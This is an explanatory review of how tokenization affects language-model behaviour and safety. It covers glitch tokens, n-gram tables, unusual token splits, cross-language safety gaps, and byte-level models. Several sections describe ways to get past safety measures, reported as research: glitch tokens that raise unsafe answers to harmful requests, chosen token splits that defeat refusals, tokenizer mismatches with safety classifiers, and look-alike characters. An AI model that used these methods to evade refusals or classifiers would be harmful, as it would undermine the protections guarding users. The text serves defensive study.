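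These figures are not comparable with Land and Bartolo's, because they include failures to count characters, and many models miscount characters even in words they know well. Counting only failures to repeat an entry, the shares are still 7–10%, and Llama 3.1 8B has 11,733 such entries, against the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. One of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B is "rastructure", a piece of "Infrastructure", which resembles the "merely confused" group of 2023 more than " SolidGoldMagikarp". Model size also affects the results, as Llama 3.1 70B fails on 28% fewer entries than the 8B model with the same vocabulary. Tang and colleagues therefore show that the misbehaviour persists in both transformers and Qwen's hybrids, but not how much of it comes from a lack of training.

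The evidence on closed models is thinner. Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many tokens already known to cause problems in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o had a new tokenizer and new problem tokens, several apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidate tokens caused failures in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3. Tang and colleagues list GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as still affected, citing user reports. But the post they cite for Claude, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, describes a failure triggered by the ordinary phrase "see the below" followed by a dash, not by a barely trained token. The model seems to treat the phrase as an unfinished prompt and continue it.

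### Safety, prevention and repair

A glitch token puts the model in a state that its safety training probably never covered. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them. When they replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string, the rate fell to 6.1%. The text was identical, so the difference came from the tokens. A monitoring probe fitted on ordinary text was also never trained on activations of this kind, so its score on them means little.

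The failures can also look harmless. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a model described a game about building forts when it was asked about "fortawesome", a single glitch token. When it was asked about "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. An agent that reads such a string in a web page or database may pass the mistake on without anyone noticing.

Glitch tokens also provide evidence about how developers built a model. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported suspicions that Mistral had derived it from Llama 2. Such strings directly expose the tokenizer's data rather than the model's, since the model hardly saw them. Evidence about the model's own training data comes from vocabulary entries that it saw too often. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) finds clusters of ethically concerning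 vocabulary that stand out in the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and attributes them to overrepresented text.

Preventing undertrained tokens costs little compared with training a large model. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer on text that represents the training data, processing text identically at every stage, and encoding and decoding the whole vocabulary to catch unreachable entries. A small training run then shows which embedding rows remain untrained before the expensive run begins. They also suggest limiting how much one document can contribute to a merge. Byte-level models would remove the learned vocabulary.

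Repairing a finished model is harder. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, they fixed about 40% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B but broke 6.5% of the normal tokens, so the total number of failures rose. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer could no longer build "Infrastructure". Their own method leaves the tokenizer unchanged and replaces each glitch token's ID with the alternative token sequence that the model handled best in tests. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and did not affect normal tokens. The table of replacements is fitted to a specific tokenizer and set of weights, so developers must rebuild it whenever either changes. Building it took up to about two hours on eight GPUs.

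### Rarely used rows in n-gram tables

The n-gram tables in some new models have far more rows than any vocabulary, so some of those rows may be barely trained too. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to compress these tables, counted how often each row was read over more than 700 million tokens of English web text. The most-used 1% of rows accounted for 35% of the reads in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 48% in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Some rows were never read, but they may have been read during training, which used much more data.

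Hashing makes it less likely that a row stays untrained, but it can give a rare token pair a vector trained for other pairs. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads 16 rows per token, each chosen by a separate hash from about 20 million rows. Where the hash takes a token pair, around 3,000 possible pairs share each row. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, but a rare pair will still usually share its row with more common pairs. The model then receives the vector those pairs trained instead of one close to its starting value.

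How much harm this does probably depends on the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced the design behind DeepSeek's tables. It has a gate that depends on context, so the model can learn to reduce the influence of an unhelpful row. The model also still has the ordinary token embedding. When Han and colleagues set every row to zero, the average benchmark score fell from 79.8 to 73.5 in DeepSeek's model and from 75.6 to 72.4 in Qwen's, but from 68.2 to 30.5 in Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite. Replacing every row with an average row disturbed LongCat's predictions even more than zeros did, so an uninformative row can be worse for that model than a row of zeros.

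In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two small hybrid models from scratch, and both made almost no use of their n-gram tables. Their gates closed during pretraining, and deleting the larger model's 1.8-billion-parameter table changed its loss by less than 0.001. Vollmer suggests that collisions between frequent and rare n-grams made the rows too noisy to be useful. Another suggested cause is that the early Mamba-2 layers already combined neighbouring tokens. Neither explanation is secure, because an optimizer setup error affected both training runs.

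These experiments changed or removed whole tables; they did not test prompts chosen because their n-grams were rare in training. The idea that such prompts could trigger glitch-like behaviour is therefore an inference from the mechanism. A direct test would compare the model's answers to such prompts with the affected rows intact and with those rows set to zero. Land and Bartolo's length indicator would not be enough to find the rows, because Han and colleagues found that frequently read rows tend to be longer in Qwen's table but shorter in DeepSeek's.

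## How the splitting of text into tokens affects safety behaviour

Glitch tokens are faults in particular vocabulary entries, but well-trained tokens can also cause problems. The same text can be split into tokens in different ways, and a model's safety training covers only some of them.

### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Suppose a developer runs byte-pair encoding on a tiny text that contains "greet" five times, "meet" four times, "great" twice and "seen" once. The vocabulary starts with the eight letters in these words. The most frequent adjacent pair is "e" and "e", with ten occurrences, so the algorithm adds the token "ee". The most frequent pair is now "ee" and "t", with nine occurrences, so it adds "eet". It then merges "g" and "r" into "gr", with seven occurrences, and "gr" and "eet" into "greet", with five.

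If the developer stops here, the vocabulary has 12 entries. The letters are numbered 0 to 7 in alphabetical order, followed by "ee" (8), "eet" (9), "gr" (10) and "greet" (11). To split a new text, the tokenizer cuts it into letters and applies the four merges in the order it learned them. The word "greet" therefore always becomes token 11, but six other token sequences also spell it. The table shows the usual split and three of the others.

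| Split | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| greet | 11 |
| gr + eet | 10, 9 |
| g + r + ee + t | 2, 5, 8, 7 |
| g + r + e + e + t | 2, 5, 1, 1, 7 |

The model receives only the embedding rows for these numbers. The first split gives it row 11 at one position, and the second gives it rows 10 and 9 at two positions. Nothing in these inputs indicates that they spell the same word. The tokenizer also never produces 10 followed by 9, so the model has not seen that sequence in training.

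### How well models handle unusual splits

Ordinary text reaches a model in its usual split. Unusual splits can arise when developers prune or rebuild the vocabulary of a finished model.

Models handle unusual token splits better than the mechanism suggests. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 20 English benchmarks. With random splits, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 kept 73.1%. With text split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0% respectively.

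This tolerance comes from post-training. When Zheng and colleagues split instructions into single characters, models that had only been pretrained produced garbled text such as "haviin gauests", though sometimes on the right topic. After instruction tuning, the first step of post-training, the models mostly answered fluently. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model process the text as if it were misspelt. A pretrained model continues in the same style and reproduces the supposed misspellings, whereas an instruction-tuned model writes its answer as a separate turn that need not match the instruction.

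Unusual token splits reduce model performance more in other languages than in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered average scores by 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B. Most of the loss remained when the unusual split had about as many tokens as the usual one, so longer input does not explain most of it. Unusual splits also changed the activations. When Ghosh and Jyothi used the final vector at a sentence's last token to search for the sentence's translation, the search succeeded less often with unusual splits in all three models. A probe fitted on normally split text might lose accuracy for the same reason, though they did not test one.

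A model can understand a request that has been split into tokens in an unusual way and still fail to refuse it. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work found deliberately chosen splits can defeat a model's safety training without changing the text. Those splits are a worst case, and models can still refuse requests split in other unusual ways. In the glitch-token experiments described earlier, models gave fewer unsafe answers when the researchers replaced a glitch token with other tokens that spelled the same string.

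One remedy is to train on varied splits. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a simple method: during training, the tokenizer skips each merge with a small probability, usually 0.1. If it skips the last merge in the example above, "greet" becomes "gr" and "eet". Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on word puzzles. With ordinary fine-tuning, it scored 94.0% on the usual splits and 29.8 points lower on random ones. Fine-tuning on sufficiently varied splits removed almost all of this gap without lowering the score on the usual splits.

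Ghosh and Jyothi got a weaker result when they trained Qwen3 8B on about 1,100 English science questions, each split in up to 30 ways, and tested it in all their languages. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% on usual splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% on random ones, so the relative gap stayed at about 9%. Training on varied splits may therefore help mainly on the trained task, so a developer who wants refusals to survive unusual splits would probably have to include varied splits in the safety training, though neither experiment measured refusals. A new tokenizer would not solve the problem, because any vocabulary with tokens longer than one byte allows unusual splits.

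### Prompts that end inside a token

With the small vocabulary above, the unfinished text "gree" becomes "gr" and "ee". In training, "t" never follows these two tokens, because the tokenizer would have merged all three into "greet". The model therefore learns to give "t" a very low probability where a reader would expect it.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you going to finish that?* that after "natural language processin", Llama 3.2 1B gives the missing "g" a probability of only 0.002. English prompts that end with a complete word avoid this problem, since most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging characters into tokens. Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14–25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token with the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token with six of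 the seven.

Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence and gave them the start of the repetition. Accuracy was 61 to 96 points lower when this start ended inside a token than when it ended at the previous token boundary. Larger models did no better, perhaps because they had learned the tokenizer's regularities more exactly.

This problem mostly doesn't affect chat models, because special markers separate the user's text from the answer. It could still distort a safety test that supplies the start of an answer and compares how likely the model is to continue by refusing or by complying.

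The available fixes work during text generation and need no retraining. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes token healing, which removes the last token of the prompt and then allows only next tokens that begin with the removed text. For "gree", split into "gr" and "ee", it removes "ee" and allows "eet". Removing one token is not enough here, because the tokenizer never produces "gr" followed by "eet" either. An exact method considers every token sequence that could cover the prompt, including the single token "greet". With Qwen3-32B, token healing raised accuracy to between 83% and 99%, while an exact method reached 100% and required about one extra pass through the model.

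It is unclear whether training on varied splits helps. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some punctuation tokens during training to address this problem, but did not publish a comparison. A different tokenizer can make the problem rarer. With Gemma's tokenizer, 16–33% of punctuation boundaries in code fall inside a token.

### Spelling, counting letters and typing errors

A token's number contains no information about its letters, so a model has to learn from its training text that "greet" has two e's. This partly explains why models have trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". When Zheng and colleagues split words into single characters, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, but more than a quarter of its answers were still wrong. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depends more on how often the letter occurs than on how the tokenizer splits the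 word.

*StochasTok* (2025) describes a way of randomly splitting tokens during training that improves models' knowledge of the internal structure of words. It also works on models that are already trained, with their existing vocabulary. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports gains from adding spelling information to each token's embedding, a change that also needs no new tokenizer.

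Typing errors matter more for safety, because people make them in real requests. In the small vocabulary, "greet" is one token, but the misspelling "gret" becomes "gr", "e" and "t". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on altered questions. Noise such as typing errors and stray spaces lowered accuracy by 15% of its original value in English and by 21% in the other four languages. Across all types of alteration, the average loss ranged from 17% to 27% depending on the tokenizer. Increasing model size helped only a little, as the loss was 26% at 300 million parameters and 22% at 7 billion.

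The choice of tokenizer therefore affects how well a model copes with errors. Altıntaş and colleagues recommend research on varying how text is split, but did not test this. They also tested only pretrained models on factual questions, so their results do not show how often a typing error stops a chat model from refusing. A later section covers a similar question about misspelt text and feature dictionaries.

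### Languages that need more tokens

The word "great" takes four tokens in the small vocabulary and "greet" takes one, because "greet" was more common in the text that produced the merges. A tokenizer built mostly on English likewise splits text in other languages into more tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) summarizes 2023 research that found that some languages need 2 to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, and that the price of using a model can differ by a factor of ten.

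A new tokenizer can reduce the difference. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one that lowered the average for eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18, and for Malayalam from 4.97 to 2.77. At the new average, the same number of tokens holds about 1.6 times as much text as before.

More training text for the tokenizer is not always enough. Many tokenizers first cut text into runs of letters, and merges cannot cross these cuts. In scripts such as Devanagari and Tamil, vowels after a consonant appear as attached signs, which the Unicode standard does not class as letters. A rule that matches only letters therefore cuts words at these signs. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) warns that the result looks like a shortage of data, so developers may pay to collect text that cannot help.

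Training on varied splits cannot do much to reduce the number of tokens in a text, because the usual split is already close to the shortest one, but it may help the model learn more from the text it has. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) found that skipping merges at random in both pretraining and fine-tuning helped more when data were scarce. Its experiments used encoder models, which analyse text rather than generate it.

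### The safety gap between languages

Models were also about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in well-resourced ones, even when users did not intend to elicit it, according to a 2024 study summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

The gap has since become much smaller in the strongest models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rates of unsafe answers in low-resource and high-resource languages differed by no more than one percentage point. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared English prompts with a set in four languages, including English. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the 12 models without perfect scores averaged 0.03 lower on the four-language set, and the largest drop was 0.12.

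Smaller and older models can still show a clear difference in safety between English and other languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did the translation and another model labelled the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors.

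Models are not always safer in English than in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models and found 22 that were more vulnerable in English. A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model did not understand the request. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) gives this explanation for Aya 101, which seemed much safer in Yoruba than in English but showed very low comprehension of Yoruba.

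### How much of the gap is due to the tokenizer

*The Token Tax* (2025) fitted 50 regressions of accuracy on tokens per word, and in every one accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. Languages that take more tokens per word usually also have less training text, so a correlation cannot separate the effects of the two. The paper cautions that scarce data probably explains part of the pattern.

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about safety. They measured how often six models preferred a reply that agreed with a harmful or biased user over one that refused or disagreed. The table gives the results for three of the models.

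| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues report that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts efficiently, and conclude that efficient splitting causes safer behaviour. But both models also had more training data in Indian languages, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tokenizers or the training data made the difference.

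The 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues isolate the tokenizer's effect. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested them on a wide range of benchmarks. Within each language, the best and worst models differed by 3.4 to 8.0 points on average. So the tokenizer matters, but tokens per word did not reliably predict which models did better. These models had no safety training, so the experiment measures only the tokenizer's effect on general ability.

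Shah and colleagues propose that heavy splitting damages the model's representation of a request, so the request does not trigger learned refusals. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) provides evidence against this. In lower-resource languages, the models' activations already distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and adjusting how this signal leads to refusal made the models safer without changing the weights or tokenizer. Heavy splitting therefore does not seem to erase the request's meaning, but it could still weaken the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

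There is also direct evidence that safety data is scarce. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited 20 datasets covering Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that most kinds of gap were worse for languages with fewer resources. Together, these studies suggest that training data is the larger cause, but none of them measured the tokenizer's share. Researchers could measure it by giving the 14 matched models the same safety training and comparing how often each refuses harmful requests in each language. Repeating the experiment with varied splits would show whether they reduce the gap between languages without a new tokenizer.

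### When a safety classifier has a different tokenizer

Many AI services use a second model, a safety classifier, to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The classifier splits text with its own tokenizer, so a word that is one familiar token for the main model may be several rare tokens for the classifier. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), sequences of 20 tokens from one classifier's vocabulary became about 35 tokens in another's. These were random sequences rather than real messages, and the study did not test whether the difference changed the classifiers' decisions.

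Some tokenizers also alter the text before splitting it. The tokenizer of the multilingual model XGLM, for example, converts styled Unicode letters, such as circled ones, to plain letters. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, styled text lowered accuracy by 11% with this tokenizer and by 51–61% with the other 13. If the main model and the classifier use different tokenizers and only one makes this conversion, one model may understand a message that the other cannot interpret.

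*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that one recent classifier supports 119 languages, but that the multilingual training data for such classifiers rely heavily on machine translations from English. When a classifier makes more mistakes in Malayalam than in English, its tokenizer and its training data are again both possible causes.

Training the classifier on varied splits might make it less sensitive to where tokens begin and end, but the two models would still receive different tokens. A shared tokenizer would remove that difference, but the classifier would then split the same languages badly as the main model does. A probe on the main model's own activations avoids the mismatch because those activations come from the tokens the model received, but developers have to refit the probe for each new model.

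## Byte-level models and what they would change

Many of the faults described so far come from the tokenizer, so removing it should fix them. Byte-level models do this by reading text as bytes, the units computers store it in. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter, digit or space takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Devanagari or Chinese character usually takes three. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the embedding table needs 256 rows, plus a few for special markers.

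### One byte at a time

The simplest byte-level model is an ordinary network that receives one byte per position, like the recurrent network in which Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit. Its drawback is that it has to process longer sequences. "The boys near the car greet the guy." has 36 bytes, but a tokenizer would probably turn it into nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. A byte-level transformer runs each feed-forward layer 36 times instead of 9, and each attention head computes 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 weights instead of 45. The ratio of bytes to tokens is similar for English in general. The Llama 3 tokenizer averages about 4.57 bytes per token, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), so a text of a million tokens would fill more than 4.5 million positions.

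ByT5, a family of byte-level transformers from 2022, handled noisy text well and competed with tokenized models while training on a quarter of the data, but it needed a great deal of computation, according to *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024). MambaByte (2024) used Mamba layers, whose state does not grow with the text. At 350 million parameters, it predicted text better than byte-level transformers with the same compute. A fixed-size state solves only part of the problem, because most of the computation in a large model happens in the feed-forward layers, which still run at every byte.

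Byte-level models need more training compute than tokenized ones to reach the same quality, but the ratio shrinks as models grow. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, trained plain transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters on bytes and on Llama 2's tokens. They measured quality in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better (a model that gave every correct byte a probability of one half would score 1). The byte models needed 7.9 times as much compute as the tokenized ones to reach a score of 1.0, but only 2.3 times as much to reach 0.8. If the trend continues, the two kinds will perform equally well when trained with about 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is six times the most compute used in the experiment, but only about a fiftieth of what was used to train Llama 3.1 8B, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per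 token.

The compute gap between bytes and tokens is much larger for diffusion language models. At a score of 1.2, they needed 34 times as much compute with bytes as with tokens, and the same extrapolation puts parity at about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Lee and colleagues suggest that masking causes the gap. A single byte left visible between masks conveys almost no meaning, whereas a single token is often a whole word.

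### Starting a patch where the next byte is hard to predict

Most recent designs avoid the extra computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small encoder processes the bytes, a large network called the trunk runs once per patch, and a small decoder predicts the individual bytes. MegaByte (2023) cut the text every four bytes. Our example would then begin with the patches "The ", "boys", " nea", "r th", "e ca", and one extra space at the front would move every cut.

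The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), from Meta, places the cuts where the text is hard to predict. A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters first reads the text and computes, for each position $i$, the entropy of its prediction:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log_2 p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible bytes and $x_{<i}$ is the text before position $i$. If eight letters are equally likely after "The boys near the car ", the entropy is 3 bits. If "t" has a probability of 0.95 after "gree" and one other letter has 0.05, the entropy is 0.29 bits. With a threshold of 1.5 bits, "g" starts a new patch and "t" does not. In another version of the rule, a patch starts wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next.

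The encoder then adds information about neighbouring bytes to each byte's embedding by looking up the last three to eight bytes in hashed n-gram tables, much like those in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It uses attention to pool the bytes of each patch into one vector. The trunk processes these vectors, and the decoder uses attention to bring the results back to the bytes. Easy stretches of text form long patches, so the trunk spends little compute on them.

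A patch's vector is complete only when its last byte is known, so until then the decoder has to use the trunk's output for the previous patch. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay "patch lag". To reduce it, the model computes a temporary patch vector wherever the next byte is hard to predict. In a model with about 2 billion parameters and 16-byte patches, this raised average accuracy from 48.0% to 54.2%. A plain byte model scored 54.1% but needed three to four times as much compute to run.

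### Boundaries that the model learns

BLT's boundaries come from a separate model, which its developers train beforehand. H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries together with everything else. For each byte, the model multiplies the encoder's output by learned matrices to get a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, and computes

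$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\, \lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A byte starts a new chunk when $p_t$ is at least 0.5. If the cosine is 0.8, $p_t$ is 0.1 and the byte continues the current chunk. If it is −0.2, $p_t$ is 0.6 and the byte starts a new one. The trunk receives only the encoder's vectors at the bytes that start chunks.

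A yes-or-no decision is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and so gives no gradient. H-Net therefore blends the trunk's outputs when a boundary is uncertain, which makes the result depend smoothly on $p_t$. An extra term in the training objective keeps the number of chunks near a target. Chunks average 4.5 to 5 bytes, close to the length of ordinary tokens. The trunk can be another H-Net that groups chunks into larger ones.

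The units a model learns don't necessarily match a tokenizer's. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (2026) compares the two in English, Hindi and Telugu and calls the learned ones "fundamentally distinct". But even plain byte models learn something like token boundaries. Lee and colleagues used the entropy of a byte model's predictions to guess where Llama 2's tokens begin, scoring 0.829 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

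### Converting a tokenized model

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so several groups have instead replaced the tokenizer of a trained model. Pagnoni and colleagues put the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into BLT's trunk and trained a new encoder and decoder around it, using a tenth of the encoder and decoder's learning rate for the trunk. The result scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.3% for the original model and 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of text. The drop from the original was much larger on easy science questions, from 83.4% to 66.6%.

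*Bolmo* (2025) applies the idea to Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2. Bolmo has a small recurrent encoder for the bytes, followed by a boundary predictor and the Olmo 3 transformer. The German company Aleph Alpha put a byte-level encoder and decoder around a Llama trunk that works on whole words. Removing the large vocabulary tables shrank the model from 8 billion parameters to just under 7 billion.

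### How they compare with tokenized models

The result depends on what the researchers hold equal.

| Comparison | Held equal | Measure | Tokenized | Byte-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues, 8B, entropy patches | training compute | accuracy, 7 tasks | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| Lee and colleagues, plain bytes | training compute | accuracy, 7 tasks | 46.2% (717M) | 41.7% (180M) |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2B, plain bytes | training text | accuracy, 8 tasks | 55.9% | 54.1% |
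| The same, 4-byte patches with temporary vectors | training text | accuracy, 8 tasks | 55.9% | 56.2% |

Models with good patch designs roughly match tokenized models, while plain byte models fall somewhat short. BLT's 1.1-point lead is slightly inflated because its entropy threshold was lowered at test time, which gave it more patches and more compute per answer.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that tokenized models perform better at equal compute and byte models perform better at equal parameter count. Their byte models do more computation per word, which explains much of that advantage. Running a tokenized model's layers four times closed most of the gap.

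Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models with about 350 million parameters on the same bytes in the same order, with nearly equal compute. The tokenized model scored 5.2% better in bits per byte and answered 16.5% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 7.0% for the byte model. Their most useful finding is that the testing procedure can easily reverse such a result. On code, the tokenized model scored 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656, where lower is better. When they tested the tokenized model on passages longer than those it was trained on, its score worsened to 0.843, which made the byte model look better. They trained each model only once and used an unusually small vocabulary of 8,000 entries, so the exact margins may not hold elsewhere.

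Byte-level models handle noisy text better than tokenized models. Pagnoni and colleagues altered a multiple-choice test of everyday situations in five ways, such as random capitals and repeated letters. The byte-level model BLT averaged 64.3%, and a tokenized model with the same training data averaged 56.9%. The gap was smaller (58.2% to 53.8%) when a tenth of the characters were deleted, the change most like a typing error. Llama 3.1, a tokenized model with 16 times as much training data, also averaged 64.3%. A tokenized model can therefore become as robust as BLT, but it seems to need far more text.

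On CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and text editing, BLT spelled out 99.9% of words correctly and the tokenized model 1.1%. BLT did worse than the tokenized model on one word-level task, deleting a given word (56.1% against 75.5%). The gap between byte-level and tokenized models depends heavily on the models and the test conditions. The tokenized model compared with BLT has 8 billion parameters and scored 27.5% over the whole benchmark, while a tokenized model from Wang and colleagues with only 1 billion parameters scored 76.4%. Their byte model of the same size scored 99.6%.

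Byte-level models improve on tokenized models in languages with little training text, but from a low starting point. On a standard 0 to 100 scale for overlap with a human translation, BLT averaged 14.0 when translating 27 languages into English, compared with 12.1 for the tokenized model. Bengali rose from 4.7 to 12.7 and Malayalam from 1.8 to 3.5. When translating from English, BLT averaged 6.4 and the tokenized model 5.9, though BLT did worse in Thai and Vietnamese. Hwang and colleagues also report a gain in Chinese, with H-Net scoring 66.3% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, compared with 59.9% for a tokenized transformer.

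### Problems that disappear

Byte-level models have almost no unused vocabulary entries. Their embedding table has one row per byte value, so it has no row for a string like " SolidGoldMagikarp", and training text contains nearly every byte value many times. Thirteen of the 256 values never occur in valid UTF-8, so their rows stay untrained, but ordinary text cannot contain them either.

A string also has only one byte sequence, so nobody can give a plain byte model the same string in an unusual split.

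For byte-level models such as BLT and H-Net, prompts that end in the middle of a word are no longer a special case. Pagnoni and colleagues designed BLT so that later bytes never change earlier boundaries, whereas with a tokenizer they can. H-Net has the same property because each boundary depends only on the bytes up to that point. Both models can therefore continue "gree" with "t" just as they did in training.

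The mismatch between a chat model and its safety classifier disappears only if both read bytes and neither alters the text first.

### Problems that shrink

A typing error changes less of the input to a byte-level model, where "gret" differs from "greet" by only one missing byte. But the noise results show that the error still reduces accuracy. Byte-level input also helps with questions about letters, though the model still gets many wrong. After equal fine-tuning on CharBench, Maliyawala and Lisal's byte model answered 53.7% correctly, compared with 40.0% for its tokenized counterpart.

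Some languages would still need more computation than others, but for a different reason. UTF-8 uses about three bytes per Hindi character, so a plain byte model needs about three times as many positions for a Hindi word as for an English word with the same number of characters. Grouping bytes into patches can compensate, depending on the rule that sets the boundaries. One simple rule starts a new patch after any byte that is not a Latin letter, a digit or the continuation of a longer character. This gives roughly one patch per word in English but one per character in Hindi, because the first byte of every Hindi character triggers the rule. Entropy patches avoid this, though a small entropy model trained on little Hindi would probably predict its bytes with less certainty and so split the text into smaller patches.

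Byte-level input would probably help less with the safety gap between languages. The evidence in the previous section suggests that scarce training data is the larger cause, and a byte-level model learns from the same data.

### Problems that may return in another form

Just as a tokenizer can split one string in several ways, a byte-level model can group the same bytes into different patches. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that BLT's patches grew longer in multiple-choice questions, where repeated phrases made the next byte easy to predict, and called this entropy drift. To limit it, they reset the entropy model's context at each line break and used the patching rule based on rises in entropy. The patches in a request can still depend on the text before it, so a user who cannot choose the patches directly can influence them by choosing that text. Whether this ever weakens a refusal is unknown.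 *Broken Tokens?* showed that chat models tolerate most unusual token splits, which suggests that the average effect would be modest, but it provides little evidence about text chosen to cause trouble.

Rare byte sequences could act like glitch tokens. A model's training data may include each byte of a character from an obscure script but never the bytes together. The model then receives well-trained embeddings in an unfamiliar order, which is probably less harmful than an embedding that never changed in training. BLT's n-gram tables also bring back a problem found in the n-gram tables of tokenized models, where rare sequences share rows with others. There are 16.8 million possible three-byte sequences, and far more eight-byte ones, but BLT uses a table size of 500,000.

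Look-alike characters would still be a problem for byte-level models. The Latin "a" is one byte and the Cyrillic "а" is two. If "car" is written with the Cyrillic letter, it looks the same to a reader but reaches the model as four bytes instead of three. The letter "é" also has two valid encodings, one of two bytes and one of three. A model can learn that these forms are equivalent only from examples, but its developers can instead convert them to a single form before the model reads them. The noise tests on BLT did not include such characters.

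### Where a probe would read

Most interpretability methods assume that each word, or large piece of a word, has its own activation. In a plain byte model, "boys" has four activations, one per byte, and the model computes the first before processing the rest of the word.

Wang and colleagues had a byte model with 1 billion parameters copy strings of English words without spaces. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words and returned to the same position for several letters in a row. The model seems to collect a word's information there. They then replaced the activations in each span of about four bytes with their average throughout layers 21 to 27 of 28. The model still performed close to normal on ordinary tasks, while the same change badly damaged a tokenized model. A probe in those layers could therefore probably use an average over a word's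 bytes, although the experiment did not test whether properties such as harmfulness survive the averaging.

Patch models contain three networks, so researchers must also choose which one to probe. The trunk is the natural place, but its vectors hold different information in different designs. BLT pools all the bytes of a patch. H-Net keeps the encoder's vector from the first byte of a chunk. Because the encoder reads from left to right, that vector holds the earlier text and only one byte of the new chunk. If "boys" were a single patch or chunk, a probe for it would belong at its own patch in BLT but at the start of the next chunk in H-Net.

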